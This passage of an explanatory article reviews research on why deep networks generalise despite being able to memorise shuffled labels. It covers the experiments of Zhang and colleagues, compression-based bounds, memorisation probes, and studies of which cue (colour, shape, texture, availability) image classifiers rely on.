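| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Shuffled labels: training | Shuffled labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
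| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

On ImageNet, the network fitted 95.2% of the shuffled labels, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Convolutional networks also reached zero training error on random pixels and on noise, for which Zhang and colleagues give no test scores. When only some of the labels were random, the networks again fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set, and the test error rose steadily to 90% as the share of random labels increased.

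Memorising shuffled labels took longer than learning the true ones, but only by what Zhang and colleagues call a small constant factor. With shuffled labels, the loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly. Networks began to converge sooner on random pixels and noise than on shuffled labels, possibly because two photographs of cats resemble each other more than two random images do, which makes it harder to give them different labels.

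### Training with and without regularisation

To test whether regularisation is what stops networks from memorising real data, Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay, data augmentation and dropout. Data augmentation alters each training image at random, for example by cropping or flipping it. Dropout disables a random selection of units at each training step, and only the ImageNet network used it. The table shows test accuracy with true labels.

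| Network | All techniques | Augmentation only | Weight decay only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 89.3% | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 79.7% | 77.4% | 76.1% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 77.8% | 73.0% | 67.2% | 59.8% |

Removing the techniques lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 18 points, a large loss, on ImageNet. Without any of them, the ImageNet network still classified 59.8% of new photographs correctly among 1,000 categories, so it had plainly learned something general.

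Regularisation did not reliably prevent memorisation either. With weight decay, the small Inception and the larger fully connected network still fitted all the shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, and the smaller fully connected network fitted 99.2%. With randomly flipped and rotated images, Inception fitted 99.3% after longer training. On ImageNet, the network fitted 91.2% of the shuffled labels with both dropout and weight decay. Only AlexNet failed to converge on shuffled labels with weight decay. Regularisation can therefore stop a particular network from memorising, but the other networks generalised from true labels under settings that also let them memorise shuffled ones.

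### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising takes little machinery. Their theorem concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions and any $n$ target values, there is a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights that gives exactly the right value at every point. It has the form

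$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot x - b_j,\, 0)$$

The vector $a$ has $d$ entries and turns each point into a single number. Almost any choice of $a$ gives the $n$ points different numbers, which we can sort as $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_n$. We then place a threshold $b_j$ just below each $x_j$, so that $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$. Unit $j$ is on only for the $j$-th point and later ones. The output at the first point therefore depends only on $w_1$, at the second only on $w_1$ and $w_2$, and so on, so we can set the weights one at a time.

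Take the three points (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 3), with the arbitrary labels 1, 0 and 1. With $a = (1, 1)$ they become the numbers 1, 3 and 5, and the thresholds can be 0, 2 and 4. The outputs of the three units at the three points give the equations

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\3&1&0\\5&3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\\w_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row gives $w_1 = 1$. The second gives $3 + w_2 = 0$, so $w_2 = -3$. The third gives $5 - 9 + w_3 = 1$, so $w_3 = 5$. If the third label were 0, only $w_3$ would change, to 4. The numbers on the diagonal are always positive, so a solution exists for any labels. The network has 2 weights in $a$, 3 thresholds and 3 output weights, for a total of $2 \times 3 + 2 = 8$ parameters.

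Fitting these points perfectly barely constrains the network's output between them. For example, the new point (2, 2) becomes the number 4, halfway between points labelled 0 and 1, but the network's output there is $4 - 6 + 0 = -2$.

A cropped CIFAR-10 image consists of $28 \times 28 \times 3 = 2{,}352$ numbers. With the categories numbered from 0 to 9, a network of this form could store all 50,000 labels in $2 \times 50{,}000 + 2{,}352 = 102{,}352$ weights, and the smallest network in the experiments had almost twelve times as many. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. The experiments showed that gradient descent finds memorising solutions in ordinary networks.

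### The argument about capacity

Zhang and colleagues concluded that traditional theory could not explain why networks generalise. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Traditional theory explains a small gap between training and test error by a limit on capacity, the range of rules a network can represent or reach. If the range is narrow, a rule that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by luck.
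2. The same network, trained by the same optimiser with the same settings, fits both the true labels and the shuffled ones.
3. Any measure of capacity that ignores the labels therefore has the same value in both cases.
4. With shuffled labels, the gap between training and test error is 90 points. A valid bound on the gap that uses such a measure must allow at least that much.
5. The bound must then allow 90 points with the true labels too. The small Inception's actual gap was 14 points, and the bound cannot explain why it was so much smaller.

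One of the measures they had in mind is Rademacher complexity, which is almost a description of the experiment. For images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a class $\mathcal{H}$ of two-way classifiers with outputs of $+1$ or $-1$, it is

$$R = \text{average over } s \text{ of } \left(\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{s_1 h(x_1) + \dots + s_n h(x_n)}{n}\right)$$

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random labels. Each image gets a label $s_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ by coin toss, and the complexity is the agreement between these labels and the best-fitting classifier in the class, averaged over many rounds of tosses. A class that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, the maximum, which makes the resulting bound on test error useless. The measure depends on the images but not on their real labels.

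Another measure, uniform stability, is how much replacing a single example can change the outcome of training. It depends only on the training algorithm, so it too is the same for true and shuffled labels.

These experiments show that the network can represent memorising solutions and that gradient descent can reach them. Gradient descent might still select different kinds of solution for different labels, and Zhang and colleagues looked for such a preference in simpler models.

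In a linear model with more parameters than examples, infinitely many solutions fit the training labels exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters). Zhang and colleagues computed minimum-norm solutions for a kernel method, which predicts labels from weighted similarities to the training images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the solution that fitted every training label had a test error of only 1.2%. But a small norm did not reliably predict good generalisation. When they passed the digits through a bank of Gabor filters before fitting, the norm rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error fell to 0.6%.

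### Preferences among solutions

The kernel result also shows that models other than deep networks can fit their training set exactly and still generalise. Wilson (2025) bases a reply on this observation in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He agrees that Rademacher complexity fails to explain the experiments, but thinks decades-old frameworks do explain them, and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did".

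His central idea is the soft inductive bias. A traditional modeller prevents overfitting by ruling solutions out, for example by allowing only straight lines or parabolas. One can instead allow every solution and prefer some to others. Wilson's example is a polynomial $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$ with a penalty that grows with the order of the term:

$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

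If the data lie on a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty uses only $w_0$ and $w_1$, even when many other terms are available. If the data are noise, the model uses the high-order terms despite their penalty. Wilson shows a polynomial of order 150 that fits simple data with a simple curve and can also fit pure noise perfectly. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in networks, but the polynomial is simple enough to understand completely.

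The formal version is a bound that depends on the particular rule a network has learned. Before seeing the data, assign every possible rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with weights that sum to at most 1. For error rates, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

One suitable weighting assigns $2^{-K}$ to a rule whose shortest description takes $K$ bits. Nobody can compute $K$, but the size of any compressed file that stores the network is an upper limit on it.

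Suppose that a network fits 50,000 true labels and compresses to 10,000 bits. With $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is $\sqrt{(6{,}931 + 4.6)/100{,}000} \approx 0.26$, so the test error is at most about 26%. If the network instead fits 50,000 shuffled labels in ten categories, the labels can be recovered from the images and the network. A random list of that length almost always takes at least $50{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 166{,}000$ bits, so the compressed network almost always needs at least that many. The square root then exceeds 1, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee. The bound distinguishes the two cases because it depends on the compressed size of the fitted network, not on the range of possible solutions.

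Wilson reports that such bounds give meaningful guarantees even for models with billions of parameters. He also shows that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results by fitting noisy labels perfectly while still generalising reasonably well. For both this method and a ResNet, the probability of producing the training labels before training falls as more labels are altered. This probability corresponds to a bound of the same family.

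Some evidence from inside networks fits this account. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the inner layers had low rank in networks trained on true labels and much higher rank in networks trained on random ones. The rank of a layer is the number of linearly independent rows in its table of weights. A 512 by 512 table has 262,144 entries, but if its rank is 20, it can be stored as two smaller tables with 20,480 entries in total. Low rank therefore makes a network easier to compress.

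The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues rejected measures that ignore the labels, and wrote that nobody had yet found a formal measure by which such large models are simple. Compressed size is a good candidate. The bound does not explain why gradient descent arrives at a compressible network when an incompressible one would fit the training labels equally well.

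The bound also does not rule out shortcuts, because it limits only the error on an ordinary test. In the CIFAR-10 photographs described earlier, one of 50,176 pixels marked the category. A rule that stores a position and a colour for each of ten categories needs about 400 bits, so the same formula guarantees an error of at most about 5% on an ordinary test, but it gives no guarantee for photographs without the pixel.

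### Simple patterns before noise

Both Zhang's argument and Wilson's reply leave open whether networks memorise real data as separate examples. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that training proceeds differently on real data than on noise.

In one experiment, a fully connected network was trained for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points, and its errors on each of 1,000 examples were counted. If a network stored examples one by one, they should all be about equally hard to learn. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and many others wrong almost every time. With noise as the inputs, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. With real images and shuffled labels, the differences were between these two extremes, which suggests that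 the network still used some patterns that the images share.

They also mixed true and random labels. Accuracy on new, correctly labelled images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then declined. This can happen because the correct label can remain the most common one for each category even when most labels are random. Suppose that 80% of the labels in a ten-category collection are replaced at random. A random label is correct one time in ten, so 28% of the cat photographs still have the label "cat", while each of the nine wrong labels appears on only 8%. A network that learns the most common label for things that look like cats will classify new cats correctly. To lower its training error further, it has to learn the other 72% as individual exceptions, which makes it less accurate on new images.

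Arpit and colleagues measured complexity by counting the images whose predicted label could be changed by an imperceptible change to their pixels. A high count means the network has divided the space of images into many small regions. The count rose during training, most sharply when the network began to fit the wrong labels, and ended higher for noise than for real data.

They conclude that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards, probably because the many images that share a pattern push the parameters in the same direction. But a simple pattern may not be the intended one, since thousands of images also share the planted pixel.

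Although regularisation does not prevent memorisation, Arpit and colleagues found that dropout considerably slowed the fitting of random labels at settings that barely affected accuracy on real data, especially when combined with adversarial training. Such techniques may therefore delay memorisation until after the network has learned the useful patterns.

Training on random labels shows how much a network can memorise, but not how much it memorises during ordinary training. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes measuring this by adding outputs trained to predict random labels from the network's inner layers while the network learns the real task. The more accurate the predictions from a layer, the more that layer encodes about individual images. Discouraging such memorisation sometimes helps generalisation, but sometimes harms it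 because a network may need to remember unusual but correct examples.

### Useful features from random labels

A network can learn something about images even from fully shuffled labels if the training procedure changes slightly. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) repeated the shuffled-label experiment with strong data augmentation. At each step, the network received photographs altered by random crops, flips and colour changes, and sometimes a blend of two photographs. All versions of a photograph kept the same random label.

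The network consisted of a ResNet-18 and a small head that turned the ResNet's output into labels. To find out what the network had learned, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that works from the outputs of an inner layer. For each new image, the probe finds the 20 training images with the most similar outputs and picks the most common true label among them. The table gives the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 using the ResNet's output.

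| Training | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | 40.6% |
| Shuffled labels | 12.4% |
| Shuffled labels with augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels | 83.6% |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3% |

Without augmentation, memorising the shuffled labels destroyed most of the useful information that even a random network passes on. With augmentation, the network learned features that distinguish cats from ships, although no label had indicated the difference. It also fitted every shuffled label on the unaltered training images. It memorised these labels in the head, where a probe for the true categories did no better than guessing.

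Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. Augmentation produces so many versions of each photograph that a network cannot store each one separately. When they gave every version its own random label, fitting became harder as the number of versions grew, and eventually the network could not fit them all in the training time allowed. If the versions share a label, the network can use less capacity by treating them as the same photograph, which requires features that don't depend on the crop or the tint. Such features also help distinguish real categories.

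A control experiment supports this explanation. It replaced the altered versions of each of 1,000 photographs with 50 different photographs of the same true category, all with the same random label. The probe scored 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for altered versions of 1,000 photographs. Fifty different cats have no more in common with one another than with cats that have other labels, so the network has no shared feature to use and must memorise each photograph.

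The result required long training. For about 3,000 passes through the data, neither the loss nor the probe results improved, and then both improved rapidly. Zhang and colleagues had also fitted shuffled labels with augmented images, but they measured only the network's answers, which would not have revealed the features.

### Recovering the true labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the true categories could be recovered from networks that had memorised corrupted labels without augmentation. For each category, their probe finds the main directions in which a layer's outputs vary. It then assigns a new image to the category whose directions make the smallest angle with the image's output. They built one version of the probe with the corrupted training labels and another with the true labels. The table shows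 test accuracy at the best layer of each network, with 80% of the training labels replaced at random.

| Network and data | Network | Probe with corrupted labels | Probe with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 32.1% | 83.4% | 95.8% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 25.6% | 73.9% | 79.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20.0% | 43.9% | 65.8% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 3.4% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

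The probe results in the middle column are more surprising, because that probe had no more information about the labels than the network did. The network's inner layers evidently preserved much of the difference between categories, while its final answers reflected the individual labels it had memorised. Ketha and Ramaswamy then used the probe to correct the training labels and trained the networks further, which improved test accuracy in many but not all cases.

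It is harder to tell how much of this the networks had learned. In a control experiment, Ketha and Ramaswamy applied the same probe to untrained networks with random parameters, and it often still outperformed the trained networks' own answers. In most cases the probe did even better on at least one layer of the trained network, but for MNIST with 80% of the labels replaced, the probe with corrupted labels did better on the untrained network. The rise from 32.1% to 83.4% therefore cannot be clearly attributed to training.

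When all the labels were random, the probe found nothing unless it was given the true labels. With them, it scored 95% on MNIST, 69% on Fashion-MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-100. The MNIST score shows only that the memorising network had kept the information needed to tell most digits apart, since the kernel method of Zhang and colleagues classified 98.8% of the digits correctly straight from the pixels. On CIFAR-10, where the categories are harder to separate, Anagnostidis and colleagues found that the early layers of a memorising network kept most of their usefulness to a probe, while the later layers lost nearly all of it.

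### Twenty networks with the same memorised labels

Different networks that memorise their training labels might still agree on new images if each network gave a new image the label of the most similar training image and they all judged similarity in the same way. Attri and Guth (2026) tested this in *Memorization in image classification* with 20 convolutional networks in each of three conditions: true labels, shuffled labels and images of random pixels. All 20 networks in a condition had the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training examples and differed only in their random starting parameters.

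They measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If network $m$ gives the labels the probabilities $p_m$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all $M$ networks, it is

$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one label has all the probability. Two networks that are both certain of the same label have a divergence of zero. If they are certain of different labels, the average is split evenly between the two, and the divergence is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Two networks that are equally unsure about everything also have a divergence of zero, so the measure separates disagreement from mere uncertainty.

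Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on both training and test images. Networks trained on shuffled labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images by the end of training, but on test images they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Their predictions on test images depended on their starting parameters. With random pixels, disagreement was close to the level expected if the networks' predictions were independent. With shuffled labels on real photographs, it stayed somewhat lower, so the networks' predictions on new images were still slightly related.

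Attri and Guth also measured how often a network must see each example to memorise it. They used between 3,125 and 50,000 training images and recorded $t_{95}$, the number of passes through the data until training accuracy first reached 95%. Each pass presents every image once. The results roughly followed the curve

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of images. When they kept the batch size and the length of the training steps fixed, $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. Taking $b = 75{,}000$ gives the following numbers of presentations per image.

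| Condition | $a$ | 3,125 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34.3 | 11.8 |
| Shuffled labels | 34.7 | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53.4 | 30.9 |

The fall is unsurprising for true labels, since each additional cat image helps the network learn the others. A shuffled label contains no information about any other label, yet each image still needed about 22 fewer presentations in the larger set. Attri and Guth take this as a sign that networks do not memorise examples independently, but they have not identified the mechanism.

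Multiplying the formula by $n$ gives the total number of presentations, $an + b$, which is a constant number for every image plus a fixed number of about 75,000. With 108 images in each batch, the fixed part amounts to about 700 updates of the parameters. A network may need that many updates before it can fit anything, and a larger dataset spreads them over more images. This would also explain why $b$ hardly differs between conditions. The number of presentations for shuffled labels also fell when Attri and Guth enlarged the batches so that every pass had the same number of updates. But they lengthened the training steps in proportion, so that result does not show whether this explanation is right.

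Larger datasets also need larger networks. For shuffled labels, the number of units needed per layer grew roughly as $n^{0.4}$, so sixteen times as many images needed layers about three times as wide. A network close to its limit might well take longer to memorise more examples. That could be why Arpit and colleagues found the opposite trend in fully connected networks, which needed more passes to fit noise as the dataset grew.

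This small study used one image collection, one basic network design and about 15 hours of computing on a single graphics processor. The curve has two adjustable parameters and was fitted to at most five dataset sizes, with one training run for each. Some of the runs on random pixels never reached 95%. Attri and Guth present the curve as a compact description of their measurements and advise against extrapolating from it.

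## Which cue a network picks when several would do

Networks trained on shuffled labels could only memorise individual images, but ordinary training sets usually contain several cues that predict the label. In photographs of cows, for example, the animal's outline, its coat and the pasture all predict the label. Researchers have three explanations for which cue a network will use, and they often fail to distinguish between them.

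### Three hypotheses

According to the predictivity hypothesis, a network uses the cue that most often gives the right label in the training data. According to the simplicity hypothesis, it uses the cue with the simplest rule. According to the availability hypothesis, it uses the cue it can extract most easily from the input. Ease of extraction depends partly on the cue's simplicity, but also on its size, how strongly it stands out and how often it is repeated.

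Pasture is predictive, simple and large, so all three hypotheses explain why a network would use it. To tell the hypotheses apart, an experimenter has to control the cues during training and then test the network on inputs where the cues indicate different labels.

| Cues in the training data | Predictivity | Simplicity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable and equally prominent, one with a simpler rule | no consistent preference | simpler cue | simpler cue |
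| Equally prominent, a simple one right 80% of the time and a complex one right 90% | complex cue | simple cue | simple cue, unless the gap in reliability is too large |
| Equally reliable, with equally simple rules, one larger | no consistent preference | no consistent preference | larger cue |

### Redundant colours, shapes and textures

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images, each with one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on sets of 4,900 images in which two of the three features always went together. If every triangle was red, for example, a network could classify triangles by either shape or colour.

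Linear probes on the outputs of the upper layers measured how easily each feature could be decoded after training. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was easier to decode. When shape and texture both did, shape was easier. The other feature was sometimes harder to decode than it had been before training. Untrained networks already showed the same order, with colour easiest to decode and texture hardest.

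Decoding measures what a layer encodes, which may differ from what the network's answers depend on. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen measured the answers. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 contained an easy feature that a single weighted sum can compute. The other 16 contained a hard feature based on exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two conditions holds), which takes at least one hidden layer to compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy feature matched it from 50% to 100%.

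A five-layer fully connected network relied on the hard feature when the easy one predicted the label poorly, so it was able to learn the hard feature. But when the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network already relied more on the easy feature, even though the hard one was right 90% of the time. If the two features make their errors independently, they conflict in 26 of every 100 examples. The hard feature is right in 18 of those, so a network that follows the easy feature is right in only 8.

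This result contradicts the pure predictivity hypothesis, but reliability still mattered, because the network switched features as the easy one became more reliable.

### Four equally reliable cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made all the cues equally predictive. They trained networks on small images of simple shapes on a black background, in which colour, shape, scale and orientation all indicated the same label, out of three possible labels. They then tested the networks on every combination of the cues and calculated how often each network gave the label indicated by each cue. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues.

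The researchers trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points. All three scored nearly 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer ignored the other cues, while the ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When they removed colour as a cue, scale took its place. On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age were equally reliable, all three architectures favoured ethnicity, followed by gender and then age. None of these cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so they probably also used something unlabelled.

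Scimeca and colleagues explain the order of preference by how simple each cue is. Nobody can compute the length of a cue's shortest description, so they estimated its complexity by counting the parameters in the smallest ResNet that could learn to label the training images by that cue with less than 1% error.

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
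| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This matches the ResNet's order of preference. The proposed reason is that simple rules take up more of the space of possible parameters. Earlier theoretical work suggests that if someone chooses a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a particular rule $f$ with complexity $K(f)$ has an approximate upper limit:

$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

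Here $a$ is positive, and neither $a$ nor $b$ depends on the rule. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the limit by a factor of $2^a$, so complex rules must be rare. The formula sets only an upper limit, so a particular simple rule may also be rare.

To estimate how common each kind of solution is, the researchers started from a network that used one cue, shifted its parameters by a random amount and retrained it on the ambiguous images. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while networks that had used other cues increasingly switched to colour. Colour took the largest shift to change the outcome, followed by shape, scale and orientation. Shape and scale are in the opposite order from the table, so this ranking agrees well but not completely with simplicity.

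The parameter count is also an odd measure of simplicity, because it reflects how hard a cue is for this kind of network to learn, which is closer to availability. A short program can compute the orientation of a shape on a black background, but the ResNets in the experiment could not learn it.

### Predictivity and availability varied separately

In both studies, the favoured cue was easier to learn in several ways at once. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built data in which they could adjust availability without changing the rule. Each example starts from two numbers, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$, and the sign of each number predicts which of two labels is correct. The core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut at most as often. The network received a list of 100 numbers:

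$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

The directions $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random but fixed. The amplification $\alpha$ makes a feature larger without adding information, and the ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ sets how available the shortcut is compared with the core feature.

As with the pasture behind a blurred animal, some use of the shortcut can be correct. The researchers therefore compared each network with an ideal classifier, which they found by linear discriminant analysis. This method weights each feature by how far apart it places the two classes, after allowing for information that the features share. Suppose the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%. With a standard deviation of 1, the class averages are then about 1.04 and 1.28 from zero. The features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class, which makes the ideal weights proportional to

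$$1.04 - 0.6 \times 1.28 = 0.27 \quad\text{and}\quad 1.28 - 0.6 \times 1.04 = 0.66$$

The ideal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. Amplifying a feature doesn't change the classifier's answers, because if the feature becomes 64 times as large, the classifier can divide its weight by 64.

The researchers tested each network and the ideal classifier on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two features. With the answers $\hat{y}$ written as $+1$ or $-1$, the measure of reliance is

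$$\text{reliance} = \left|\text{average of } \hat{y}\,\text{sign}(z_s)\right| - \left|\text{average of } \hat{y}\,\text{sign}(z_c)\right|$$

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and $-1$ for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the ideal classifier's. Suppose both classifiers give the answer the two features indicate when those features agree, but when they conflict, the network follows the shortcut 70% of the time and the ideal classifier follows it 40% of the time. Their reliances are 0.4 and $-0.2$, so the bias is 0.6.

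The standard network in these experiments was fully connected, with eight layers of 128 ReLU units. When the features were equally predictive, it favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, it favoured the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. Neither predictivity nor the simplicity of the rule can explain this, because amplification changes neither.

Deeper networks were more biased when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. To test the effect of nonlinearity, the researchers trained networks that differed only in their units. The shortcut and the core feature were equally predictive, but the shortcut was amplified 32 times as much. Networks with linear units, which only add and multiply by constants, were relatively unbiased. Networks with ReLU or tanh units (tanh is an S-shaped function) were more biased, and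 a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

When the researchers disguised both features by passing them through random nonlinear layers, networks favoured the feature that had gone through fewer layers. Simplicity therefore seems to be one of several things that make a cue available.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer, using the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats such a network as a kernel method. Let $a_i$ be the amplification of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ the distance of its class averages from zero, which is larger for more predictive features. They prove that a linear network is equally sensitive to changes in the amplification of either feature. A ReLU network is more sensitive to feature 1 if

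$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

Given the earlier averages of 1.04 and 1.28, amplifying the shortcut about a quarter more than the core feature would be enough to make the network favour the shortcut. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias, since the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. It also assumes so little random variation that both features are almost always right. The researchers' claim that a shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks is therefore broader than what they proved.

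A test with images separates availability from simplicity more clearly. Each image had a circle and a square at random positions, and the colour of each object predicted the label. The rules for using the two objects are about equally simple, but the researchers made the circle up to five times as large as the square. When the two were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle the larger it was. When the circle was four times as large, the network was biased towards it even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

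The size of the background has a similar effect in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. When Hermann and colleagues enlarged the birds, removed patches of background or turned the background grey, networks correctly classified more birds on mismatched backgrounds. Networks may therefore rely on pasture partly because it covers a large area of the image.

### Texture against shape

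Real photographs are a harder case because nobody has set the predictivity or availability of their cues. The best-known dispute is about whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by texture or by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) with cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 composites in 16 categories from 160 photographs of objects and 48 images of textures, using style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image and gives it the surface patterns of another. All four networks in the study had correctly classified every original image.

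The shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the decisions that matched either one, compared with 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. This measure, called shape bias, is still in use, for example in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025).

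Networks may favour texture because it is highly predictive in ImageNet. A modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture does not force a network to use texture. The experiment does not show whether the original preference came from texture's predictivity or its availability.

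The result also seems to conflict with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that their networks favoured shape over texture. Their images had different textures and shapes, and texture was the hardest feature to decode before training. Texture and shape are broad categories, and either can be easy or hard to extract.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the tests that used cue-conflict images. First, the texture images also contain colour and small pieces of shape. An image of many bottles side by side counted as a bottle texture, for example, although each bottle has an outline. Second, the texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it a larger area. Third, people answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have steered them towards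 shape.

The objection about area is a point about availability, and some evidence supports it. Hermann and colleagues describe an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues in which networks answered by shape more often as the background texture faded.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

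| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

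Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The large loss from disrupting local shape supports this, but the shape and texture alterations were not equally strong. In a separate check with nearly the same settings, the filter left about 52% of the texture by the researchers' index, while the finer shuffling left only 18% of the shape. A network might lose more from shuffling because it removed more. Shuffling also creates edges that don't occur in photographs, although modern training methods, which use some similar distortions, may have prepared the networks for them.

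Comparisons within a column are safer, because people and networks saw the same alteration. When the texture was smoothed, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the ResNet-50 with basic training lost about 20%. That network therefore relied more on fine surface detail than people did, so part of the original contrast remains. With modern training, it lost 13%.

The cue a network relied on also varied with its training data. ResNet-50 networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. The texture result fits the predictivity hypothesis, since fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline.

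### Preference and dependence

Cue-conflict images test which of two cues a network follows when they disagree, whereas suppression tests how much its accuracy falls when one cue is removed. The same network can appear to use only texture on the first test and not to depend on texture on the second. Suppose it adds up 3 points of evidence from an object's texture and 2 from its shape, and needs 1.5 points to recognise the object. When the cues conflict, it always follows texture, so its shape bias is zero. When texture is removed, shape still provides enough evidence, so accuracy does not fall.

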